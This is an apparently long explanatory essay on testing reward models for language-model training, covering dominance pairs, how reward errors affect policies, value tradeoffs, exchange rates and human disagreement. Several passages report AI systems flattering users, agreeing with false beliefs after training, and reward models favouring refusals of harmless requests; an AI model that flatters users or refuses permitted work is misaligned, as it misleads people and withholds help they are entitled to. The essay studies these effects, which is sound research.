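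Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their reasoning before choosing a response. The two scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The difference seems to lie in the judges' reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference explanation in 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges tested, ordinary accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance. Counting a choice as correct only when its reason also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The higher correlations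 come from a handful of judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give matching reasons. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, also both wrote the reference explanations and checked the matches.

Most reward models give a score without a reason, so testers can't check their reasoning directly. Testers can instead use a well-made dominance pair, which rules out irrelevant reasons for a correct ranking. If the two responses differ only in a factual error, a reward model can't rank them correctly by favoring bullet points.

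Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, came closest to repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment with real reward models. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and measured improvement with a separate reward model that they treated as the true standard. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

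Shang and colleagues explain this by showing that some ranking mistakes do no harm. Reinforcement learning generally makes a response more likely when its score is above the average for the policy's responses to that prompt, and less likely when it is below. On the sky prompt, the reward model wrongly scores C at 1.4 and B at 1.1. If the policy's responses average 1.6, training discourages both, and the mistake hardly matters. If they average 1.0, training encourages both and favours C, the one with the error. They therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that doesn't count a mistake when the worse response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well. Testers can compute it for dominance pairs by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their scores.

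A reward model's mistake can even help training. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre one. If it is trained on these true values, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns the best one without this delay. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt. A reward model that scored B as low as C on the sky prompt would fail a dominance pair, yet might train a policy to write A sooner.

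They found a similar effect in practice when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both. In other cases half credit worked better. Higher dominance accuracy therefore can't guarantee a better policy, even in principle, because the result also depends on the starting policy.

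### Building pairs from the policy's own text

Frick and colleagues object to tests that make the worse response by altering a good one, arguing that inserted errors differ in look and frequency from the ones a reward model encounters during training. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they built the factuality domain. Some of its incorrect responses came from language models told to include subtle errors, and others contained errors the models had made unprompted. Reward models scored lowest when all the errors were unprompted, so accuracy on inserted errors probably overstates accuracy on unprompted ones.

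The objection doesn't apply to dominance pairs found among ordinary samples. Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs are an example if the only flaw on the list is "gives a wrong answer".

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, show how the source of the text can mislead a tester. They tested whether English-to-German translation systems gave a correct translation a higher probability than a copy with one error. To see whether this method raised false alarms, they included errors that such systems almost never make, such as replacing a random noun with "Ding" (thing) or using the genitive case after prepositions that need the dative.

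Small systems trained to imitate larger ones preferred the wrong genitive 8.8% of the time on pairs made from human translations, but only 0.4% of the time on pairs made from machine translations. The human translations were unlike anything the small systems would write, so their choices on that text were weak evidence of their normal output. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend building pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a system will normally produce. They still consider human text useful for testing how systems handle unfamiliar input.

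A reward model doesn't write the text it scores, so the finding carries over only by analogy. The relevant text is the policy's. Wen and colleagues tested this directly and got mixed results. Of the four language models they sampled test responses from, the policy's starting model gave the best predictions for PPO but the worst for best-of-N. The experiment included no human-written responses, so it doesn't show whether human text would have done worse.

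Starting from the policy's own responses still makes sense. A tester could ask the policy why the sky is blue, pick a sound answer and add the error to it. Training changes how the policy writes, so the tester should repeat the process with later versions.

### When training lowers the better response's score

Developers may want to repair a reward model by training it on the dominance pairs it failed and keeping other pairs for the next test. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) show in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that this can lower the better response's score. They trained six Llama models with DPO, where a response's score depends on how likely the policy is to write it compared with the original model. After a training step, the preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's sometimes rose.

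For example, suppose a score depends only on the number of technical terms, and the preferred response has one while the other has two. If training on this pair reduces the value of each term by 0.1, both scores fall, but the preferred response loses 0.1 and the other loses 0.2, so the preferred response gains 0.1 relative to the other.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that the gap moves in the right direction for a broad class of methods, including Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO. The result covers adding a comparison with a very small weight to a model already at a well-defined minimum of its loss. Larger changes need stronger conditions, which large language models don't generally meet.

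Dominance accuracy depends only on gaps within pairs, so this is mostly good for the test. It is less reassuring for best-of-N selection, which compares a response with everything else in the sample. After the repair, B might correctly score above C, but its score might have dropped below that of a poor response that was in neither the training data nor the test. With DPO, the policy may also become less likely to write the better response. Developers who train on dominance pairs should therefore track the scores of both responses and rerun the best-of-N comparison afterwards.

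### The dominance test as a screen for defects

Defenders of dominance tests can reply that the tests don't need to predict overall performance. Failing an eyesight test is a good reason to refuse someone a driving licence, even though the test doesn't show who will drive best. Similarly, a reward model that often scores a response higher after someone adds a factual error has a defect that developers should know about, however well it does elsewhere.

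Malik and colleagues' training results fit this reply fairly well. A cut-off of 45% on RewardBench 2 would have rejected three of the 17 reward models, and all three produced worse policies than any of the nine ordinary ones from the policy's family. Among those nine, the scores were useless for picking the best. The example overstates how well the cut-off works, because the researchers had spoiled the three models on purpose and the cut-off was chosen after the results were known. It would also have passed the five reward models whose family or training prompts didn't match the policy's, and all five produced worse policies than the nine.

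Frick and colleagues separately found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the users' votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. The result favours setting a minimum accuracy for each flaw rather than for the average, although it also comes from only nine reward models.

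A test used to screen reward models still has to detect defects that matter. Shang and colleagues' work implies that some failures would never affect the policy, so a strict cut-off could reject a useful reward model. Passing is also weak evidence of a reward model's overall quality, partly because pairs where one response is strictly worse don't test how it weighs different flaws against each other. If every candidate passes, the test can't be used to choose between them.

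The studies above measured overall quality, so they don't show whether the test can screen for a specific flaw. An experiment could check this directly for factual errors. Researchers could train several reward models from the same starting point, varying only how many training pairs penalise factual errors. They would then measure each model's dominance accuracy on factual errors, train a policy with each model, and count the factual errors in each policy's answers. If policies trained with a reward model that gets 60% of those pairs right make no more errors than policies trained with one that gets 95% right, the test is a poor screen for that flaw.

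## What a perfect score leaves undecided about value tradeoffs

A reward model can rank every dominance pair correctly and still weigh jargon, length and factual errors against each other in almost any way. Suppose its score depends only on which flaws from a given list a response has, and adding a flaw always lowers the score. In a dominance pair, the worse response has all the better one's flaws plus at least one more, so it must score lower. This is true whatever the sizes of the penalties, so the model passes every dominance test on that list.

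A complete dominance test includes every pair of flaw sets that differ by one flaw, so a reward model can pass only if each added flaw lowers its score. Passing doesn't show how much each flaw lowers the score. If the reward model subtracts a fixed amount j for jargon and l for excess length, it can pass with any positive value of j/l, the relative weight of the two flaws.

Three flaws can occur in eight combinations, which form 28 pairs. In 19 of them, the dominance pairs, one combination has all the other's flaws and at least one more. The other nine pairs are incomparable. Of the 40,320 possible strict rankings of the eight combinations, 48 order all 19 dominance pairs correctly. Adding up a fixed penalty for each flaw can produce 12 of those 48 rankings. These 12 differ in the order of the three penalties and in whether the largest is greater than the other two combined.

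### Two scorers with identical results

Suppose two scorers, X and Y, both start from 2.0. X subtracts 0.4 for jargon (J), 1.0 for exceeding the word limit (L) and 1.2 for a factual error (F). Y swaps the first two penalties.

| Response | Flaws | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | J | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| C | J, F | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | L | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| E | L, F | −0.2 | 0.4 |

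X and Y both get all six dominance pairs right. For each, the six score differences, from smallest to largest, are 0.4, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.2. The Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking that agrees with all six pairs is also 0.25 for both. But they disagree on two of the four incomparable pairs. X ranks B above D and C above E, while Y ranks D above B and E above C. On the other two, both rank B above E and D above C.

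X penalizes excess length 2.5 times as much as jargon, and Y does the reverse. An editor filling a small text box might want X, and a teacher whose pupils give up at the first technical term might want Y.

A tester who recorded the score difference for each flaw could tell X and Y apart, because X always deducts 0.4 for jargon and Y always deducts 1.0. It is this simple only because the scorers are made up. The reward model in the earlier example had no single penalty for a factual error that a tester could have found this way. In any case, dominance accuracy ignores the sizes of the differences.

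### Which response best-of-N selection picks

A perfect dominance score keeps best-of-N selection from picking a dominated response, so both scorers pick A whenever the sample includes it. If the policy produces only B, C, D and E, X picks B and Y picks D, so X's users get jargon and Y's users get an answer that is too long.

Any undominated response can win under some set of penalties, such as one with a tiny penalty for each flaw it has and a large penalty for each flaw it lacks. A rival with any of the heavily penalised flaws loses. A rival with none of them has only flaws that the chosen response also has. If it had fewer, it would dominate the chosen response, so it must have the same flaws and tie. Even E, with its error and extra length, beats B if the penalty for jargon is large enough.

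How often this matters depends on the number of undominated responses in a sample. Suppose ten possible flaws occur independently. If each appears in 10% of responses, a sample of 16 contains a flawless response 99.9% of the time, and that response wins whatever the exchange rates are. If each appears in half of responses, about nine of the 16 are undominated on average, and the exchange rates determine which of them wins. A perfect dominance score is therefore most reassuring for a strong policy on easy prompts and least reassuring on hard prompts, where every answer involves a tradeoff.

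### How training can trade one value for another

Exchange rates also affect what a policy learns. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the common form of training that raises a policy's average reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting policy. In the ideal case, the trained policy writes each response with a probability proportional to

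(starting probability) × exp(β × score),

where a larger β means stronger training. Suppose a policy writes A 2% of the time and B and D 49% each, and β is 2. After training with X, 72% of its answers contain jargon and 22% are too long. After training with Y, those two figures change places. Both scorers raise the share of flawless answers to about 7%.

A third scorer, Z, does more damage because it subtracts 2.0 for jargon and only 0.1 for a factual error. Suppose that 90% of a policy's answers are correct but full of jargon, and 10% are plain but wrong. With β at 2, training raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 83%. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect, because Z picks a plain but wrong answer whenever the samples include one. That happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with 16. Yet Z gets every dominance pair right, since adding an error still lowers the score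 of any answer by 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula for this kind of shift. Let p be the starting share of responses with some feature, m₁ the average of exp(β × score) among those responses, and m₀ the average among the rest. Training raises the share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

If we shift the scores so that the jargon answers get 0 and the wrong answers get 1.9, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is exp(3.8), or 44.7. The formula gives 0.09 × 43.7 / 5.37 = 0.73, which is the rise in wrong answers from 10% to 83%. The direction of the change depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. A dominance pair compares an answer with the same answer plus an error. Training compares the answers the policy writes, and here the wrong answers are also the plain ones, so a flaw can become more common even though the reward model penalises it in every dominance pair.

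The same paper derives the smallest correction to the reward that stops a chosen behaviour from becoming more common. Developers can use it only if they already know which behaviour to watch, and they can't learn that from a perfect score on a dominance test.

Yamashita and colleagues trained policies with real rewards that behave a little like this. A reward equal to the share of checks passed always rises when a program passes one more check, so it would get every dominance pair right. In the FizzBuzz experiment described earlier, where only one of the 60 checks called for the output "FizzBuzz", one of five runs with this reward produced a reliable policy. With other target numbers, two or four checks called for that output, and three of five runs succeeded in each case. The fully correct program always had the highest reward, so the failed runs did not reach the best answer, which is a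 different problem from Z scoring wrong answers above jargon.

The mathematics problems with added instructions come closer to a real tradeoff. With reasoning turned off, a small language model trained on the pass rate followed every instruction on 76.0% of problems and got the mathematics right on 27.1%. Training with a reward given only for passing every check led to 55.7% on instructions and 31.4% on mathematics. Neither reward ever scores a strictly worse response above the better one, though the second often gives both the same score. Neither policy was better on both measures. The gap in mathematics is only 18 problems out of 420 and may be due to chance, but the gap in following instructions is much too large for that.

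### What dominance questions do in choice surveys

Economists who study travel use choice surveys to estimate how much people value one thing relative to another. For example, they might offer people two routes that differ in travel time and toll, then work out from many such choices how much money an hour is worth. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, point out that anyone can spot a dominant route knowing only that people dislike delay and cost. How strongly they dislike either doesn't matter, so people with very different priorities all pick the same route.

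In one simulation, 2,500 travellers who valued an hour at $10 each made eight choices between routes. When none of the eight included a dominant route, the fitted value was $9.98. When all eight did, the software couldn't produce an estimate. The simulated travellers always took the dominant route, which is consistent with any positive weights on time and cost, and scaling both weights up keeps improving the fit, whatever their ratio. A reward model trained only on dominance pairs has the same problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss can approach zero at any exchange rate. In the simulation, estimation also failed for one set in which three of the eight choices involved a tradeoff, so a few tradeoff questions may not be enough.

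The result was different when 180 real people answered the eight questions with a dominant route. The fitted value of an hour was $8.68, which could be estimated only because respondents took the worse route in about 22 of the 1,440 choices. The fitting method treats frequent mistakes as a sign that two options are close in value. Bliemer and colleagues suspect that tiredness or annoyance caused many of the mistakes, so the estimate rests on weak evidence. A respondent who made no mistakes would have revealed nothing about the value of time. Similarly, a reward model's errors on dominance pairs may suggest which penalties are small, but a perfect score provides no such information.

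*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 health surveys published in 2015 and found a dominance question in 28. The most common stated reason for including one was concern about whether respondents understood the task, followed by concern about their attention. Where data were available, between 0% and 21% of respondents chose the worse option. Only one survey was above 10%, and in that survey neither option really dominated the other.

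In almost half of the 28 surveys, researchers excluded people based on a dominance test, sometimes combined with other tests. In ten surveys, they checked whether the exclusions changed the fitted preferences, and the results were not sensitive to them in any of the ten. This suggests that dominance questions add little to what the other questions reveal about tradeoffs. Tervonen and colleagues warn against automatic exclusion, because someone may choose a more expensive treatment on the assumption that a high price suggests quality, or may make one mistake and answer everything else carefully.

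The comparison with reward models is imperfect, because passing hundreds of pairs with subtle errors takes real skill at detecting flaws, while passing one easy question only requires a person to pay attention. But a dominance test with subtler errors still doesn't show how a model prioritizes values when they conflict.

### Reward models that weigh values differently

Reward models differ in how they balance values. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons, using the part about helpfulness, the part about harmlessness, or both. They then used XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive caution, to measure how often each kind of model scored the right response higher.

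| Training comparisons | Should refuse | Should answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The two specialised kinds of reward model have nearly the same average score but make opposite errors. A dominance test would catch both if its list of flaws included "refuses a harmless request" and "helps with a dangerous one", because each kind misses one of those flaws almost every time. The test would not help with requests whose danger is disputed. In one of the paper's examples, about an email request, the harmlessness model preferred a refusal, apparently because it treated the request as a breach of privacy. The other two kinds preferred the informative answer. Whether that answer is better depends on how much weight privacy should get.

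Models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts got right only 57% of the helpfulness cases that at least one specialised model got right, and 62% of the harmlessness cases. Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict between the two objectives to units that the network uses for both. Switching off those shared units lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. The networks were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are very small by current standards, so larger reward models may separate the two objectives better.

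Leading reward models can also differ in ways nobody intended. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten of them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built from Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). It persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings, and it also appeared in the original language models.

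"Freedom" and "love" are both good answers to that question. No sensible flaw list would rank one above the other, so two reward models could both have perfect dominance accuracy and still disagree every time about which answer is better. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the preference may be weaker in whole paragraphs. Still, a developer who picks a base model for its price or speed may also be picking a set of priorities.

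Most of the recent evidence on the tradeoff between honesty and kindness comes from language models that write responses, so it bears on reward models only indirectly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of incorrect answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that much of the damage from one kind of warmth training also appeared after training on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. But it also found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy improved empathy while weakening factual recall and honesty about users' beliefs.

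Pushing models toward accuracy can also make them colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 scenarios. With an ordinary prompt, the models often flattered users or gave in to them but were rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made seven of the eight significantly more likely to withhold reassurance that the user deserved.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues asked language models what someone would say about a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the answers how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained eight models, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The base model seemed to affect this balance more than the feedback or the training method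 did. How a reward model trades one value against another may therefore be only part of what determines a policy's behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy is the closest link to reward models. They studied prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If the flaw list includes both errors and discouragement, a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them can be incomparable, because the first is wrong and the second may be unwelcome. They found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this predicted which way the policy's behaviour would move.

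### The case for total rankings

Somebody has to decide how to trade these values off, and a total ranking at least records a decision. If 65 of 100 annotators choose B over D, the Bradley–Terry formula puts B ahead by ln(65/35), or 0.62, which is close to the gap of 0.6 in X. If only 35 choose B, the result is close to the gap in Y. One well-chosen incomparable pair can separate two scorers that would stay tied on any number of dominance pairs.

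Defenders of total rankings can add that a reward model will still rank a pair that people leave unranked, because once a developer uses its scores, B will be above D or below it. If the training data include no human judgments on such pairs, the ranking may come from the base model's tendencies, as seems to have happened with "freedom" and "love". Even a crude average of human judgments may be a better source of priorities than whatever the model happened to pick up in pretraining.

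This is a strong argument for including incomparable pairs somewhere in training and testing. But a total ranking conceals disagreement. The 65 votes for B could come from a group in which everyone finds the choice close, or from one in which 65 people always put length first and 35 always put jargon first. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. Strong optimisation then gives B to nearly everyone, including the 35 who would never have chosen it. If the developers had hired 35 people who put length first and 65 who put jargon first, nearly everyone would get D.

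The three editors from the first example show how much the choice of judges can matter. A majority vote on each of the ten pairs gives the ranking A, D, B, E, C, which is the same as that of the editor who puts factual errors first. The editor who cares most about length is outvoted on three of the four disputed pairs, but the final labels don't show that the editors disagreed.

Suppose a tester uses those labels to compare X and Y, then replaces the editor who puts jargon first with one who puts length first.

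| Labels | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the original three editors | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Majority after replacing one editor | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Dominance pairs only | 6/6 | 6/6 |

Changing one editor reverses the ranking of the two scorers. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that X makes more mistakes, when in fact its choices match those of the editor who was outvoted.

Allowing annotators to answer "incomparable" avoids some of this. Drago and colleagues argue that this answer is useful because it shows where the objectives conflict, but it doesn't settle the conflict. Their method aims to recover several policies, each the best available for some weighting of the objectives, and someone still has to choose one. Testers who use total rankings instead can make that choice visible by publishing each group's votes on the incomparable pairs alongside the majority label.

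## Testing the tradeoffs separately

A reward model that passes the dominance test still has to rank B, which has jargon, against D, which is too long. The flaw list doesn't determine which is better, so testers need to find out how the model ranks them and compare that with what people want.

### Measuring exchange rates

An exchange rate is how much of one thing someone would give up for another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a player with an environmental rate of two is indifferent between keeping two game tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit. To measure a reward model's exchange rate, a tester holds the flaw in one response fixed and increases a different flaw in another response until both get the same score. This method suits flaws that come in amounts, and the result is easy to dispute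 because it is in ordinary units, such as words.

In the earlier scoring example, the reward model gave B 1.1 and D 1.3. Suppose D is 10 words over the limit, and the tester makes longer and longer versions of it by adding words that explain nothing. Then 100 teachers choose between B and each version of D. All the numbers are invented.

| D's words over the limit | Reward model's score for D | Teachers who prefer D to B |
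|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 5% |

B's score of 1.1 is halfway between D's scores at 20 and 30 words over, so the reward model penalizes B's jargon about as much as 25 extra words. The middle half of the teachers switch from D to B between 10 and 40 words, with a median of about 23, so the reward model is well inside the human range. A model with a rate of 80 words would tolerate more padding than 95% of the teachers. Neither rate is correct or incorrect, but the second model's developers should have a reason for theirs.

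The 25-word figure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score leaves equal scores equal. Other methods need more assumptions. *UtilityBench* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry formula to judgments of which errors are best and worst, then treats one error as 2.7 times as bad as another if their fitted values differ by 1. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes exchange rates from language models' choices by fitting a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of a quantity has the same effect. That curve would fit the table badly, since D loses 0.1 points between 10 and 20 extra words but 0.5 between 20 and 40.

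Harmless rewording can shift a score, so testers should repeat the measurement on many prompts and report the median. If five prompts gave rates of 12, 18, 25, 40 and 400 words, the average would be 99 but the median would be 25. Some prompts may give no rate, because D's score never falls to B's if padding has no effect on it or raises it. If padding raises D's score, the model has also failed a dominance pair.

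The rate may also depend on the starting text. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. A rate measured by padding concise answers might not hold for answers that were already long.

The same caution applies to the setting and the form of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares language models' exchange rates across five deployment contexts, using 122,500 votes per model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checks whether answers to different types of question about flights and hotel rooms fit a single dollar value for each item. If no such values fit, and the person's preferences do have dollar values, then at least one type of question must be giving wrong estimates.

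Testers can measure the human range with the choice surveys that economists and market researchers use. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes two ways of analysing these surveys that allow for differences between people. Mixed logit models estimate how weights vary across respondents, while latent class models sort respondents into groups with similar weights. Testers have to choose the questions deliberately, because few may involve a tradeoff. Only two of 16 questions do in an example from *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) that describes flights by two attributes.

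Language models are a poor substitute for the respondents. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that simulated respondents matched people's choices fairly well on one attribute at a time, but not consistently on combinations of attributes. The paper also warns that language models tend to give the most common view instead of the full range, which testers need here.

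### Comparing predictions with split votes

An exchange rate gives the point where a reward model scores two responses equally, but not how strongly it prefers one of them on either side of that point. To measure that strength, testers can use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn score differences into predicted vote shares. This is the natural check when the model is supposed to represent a population whose members disagree.

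| D's words over the limit | Teachers who prefer D to B | Predicted share | Predicted share with all scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| 20 | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| 30 | 40% | 48% | 43% |
| 40 | 25% | 40% | 23% |
| 80 | 5% | 27% | 5% |

This reward model's exchange rate is close to the median teacher's, but its predictions are too close to 50%. Tripling its scores lowers the average squared error from 0.023 to 0.0025. In practice, the tester should fit the multiplier on separate data. Rescaling can't correct a wrong exchange rate, because it doesn't move the point where the prediction is 50%.

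In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rescaling also helps language models used as judges. For Gemma-2-9B, rescaling cut the squared error from 0.116 to 0.084, and training the model to predict vote shares cut it to 0.076. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a variety of personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would predict real people's votes. Each pair also had only ten votes. If opinion is evenly split, ten votes are noisy enough that even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.025.

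Testers should compare the shares, not just the amount of disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance but opposite majorities.

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They called a pair divisive if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. The true share in MultiPref may be higher, because each pair has only four votes, and four people drawn from an evenly split population will all agree one time in eight.

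The researchers read samples of the divisive pairs and sorted the reasons into ten categories. A pair could have more than one.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The other categories covered aesthetic taste and several kinds of disagreement about refusals. Real annotators disagree about length and technical level, the two flaws that make B and D incomparable. They can even disagree about errors, since some people miss an error or think it matters less.

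Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to the two responses in a divisive pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a divisive pair had a smaller score gap than a pair people agreed on, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model got 49% and Nemotron's 70-billion-parameter model got 40%, so their score gaps didn't help identify divisive pairs. Training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote instead of the majority verdict didn't help either (44% against 46% on MultiPref).

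A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each response did better, at 62%. Its accuracy at predicting individual votes was almost the same as that of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority verdicts (66.4% against 66.3%), so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

Unlike those 2024 models, the one in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible scores for each response, so the scores can form separate clusters when people split into groups that disagree. On HelpSteer2, the helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 55.5% of responses whose human ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate clusters are therefore only a weak sign of disagreement. The predicted scores matched the human ratings for helpfulness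 better than a single overall distribution did, but they were worse on two of three measures for correctness.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how closely reward models' scores follow human ratings when people disagree. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation was 0.25 over all 500 examples and 0.11 over the 325 with the most disagreement. Part of that drop is expected, because average ratings vary less when people's opinions cancel out.

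### Testing against a declared priority order

Some organisations don't want their reward model to reflect a population's average preferences. A medical publisher, for example, may decide that accuracy always comes before brevity, whatever readers prefer. Testers can then check whether the model consistently ranks accuracy above brevity.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, from September 2026, is a recent example. Four language models answered 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with six sets of documents, three of which included the passage needed to answer it. This produced 2,400 responses and 3,600 pairs. When the documents were sufficient, the researchers ranked responses by the sequence described earlier, from attempting an answer down to completeness. Otherwise, they preferred responses that declined to answer and considered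 nothing else. They discarded 2,380 ties and kept 1,220 pairs.

| What decided the pair | All pairs | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer, with sufficient documents | 610 | 91 |
| Whether to answer, with insufficient documents | 347 | 47 |
| Support from the documents | 169 | 12 |
| Correctness | 56 | 4 |
| Completeness | 38 | 2 |
| Total | 1,220 | 156 |

A reward model could get 88% of the test set right while misranking every pair decided by support, correctness or completeness. Training on legal and general pairs, with lengths balanced in the legal ones, raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 59.3% to 84.9%. The gain is large, but it is weak evidence about how well the model applies the lower priorities. Testers should report accuracy separately for each level of the order and collect more pairs for the levels that determine few of the rankings.

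The order is also questionable because, when the documents are sufficient, it ranks any attempt above declining to answer, even if the attempt is wrong. With the right passage placed among random ones, the language models attempted an answer 78.5% of the time, but only 64.0% of all responses were fully supported, correct and complete. Nearly a fifth of the attempts were therefore flawed, yet all of them would rank above declining. Many lawyers would put a confident wrong answer last. Ranking good answers first, no answer second and bad answers last would avoid this problem.

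Labels from other language models produced the same ranking for 92% of the pairs. This agreement is evidence for the labels but not for the order. The paper presents its rule as one option among several and recommends that legal experts validate it.

Whoever has to answer for the results should have the authority to set the order of priorities. For legal advice, the law and professional rules come first, then the firm that is liable. A user has the authority to set a 60-word limit, but not to decide how the firm handles dangerous requests. Researchers who build a benchmark usually don't have the authority to set the order, so they should present theirs as an assumption.

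A strict order of criteria lets the smallest difference on the first criterion outweigh any difference on the rest. If accuracy comes first, an answer about the sky with one slightly wrong number would rank below a correct 500-word answer that no child could follow. Before using the order, testers should show some extreme pairs like this to the people who set it.

A reward model can also seem to follow a strict order when it doesn't. Scorer X from the previous section subtracts 0.4 for jargon, 1.0 for length and 1.2 for an error. On all ten sky pairs, it prefers the same response as an editor who puts errors first, then length, then jargon. But it gives 0.8 to an answer with only an error and 0.6 to a correct one with both jargon and extra length, while the editor would prefer the correct one. The original five responses include no pair with one important flaw on one side and several lesser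 flaws on the other, so the test needs to add some.

Some developers may want a reward model that can follow different priorities for different customers. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tests language models by keeping the user's request fixed and changing which of two values, such as privacy and autonomy, the instructions put first. A tester could similarly tell a reward model that plain wording matters more than length, then the opposite, and check whether B and D swap places.

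### Looking where reward models disagree

Human judgments are expensive, and many pairs don't help to choose between two reward models because both rank them the same way. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the pairs on which two models differ most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then choose the pairs with the largest value of

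|(first model's score difference) − (second model's score difference)|.

For scorers X and Y, the formula's value before rescaling is 1.2 for each of the four incomparable pairs and at most 0.6 for the six dominance pairs. Rescaling doesn't change the order here. The formula therefore finds the tradeoffs without using the flaw list. However, X and Y both score B above E and D above C, and differ only in the margin. Testers who want conflicting verdicts should also require the two models to pick different winners.

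Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models, using the ten most contested pairs for each of the 45 possible match-ups. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 450 pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks much higher on RewardBench 2, came last at 24.9%. These percentages are relative because, when two models pick different winners, only one can agree with the judge. The average over the ten models was 50%.

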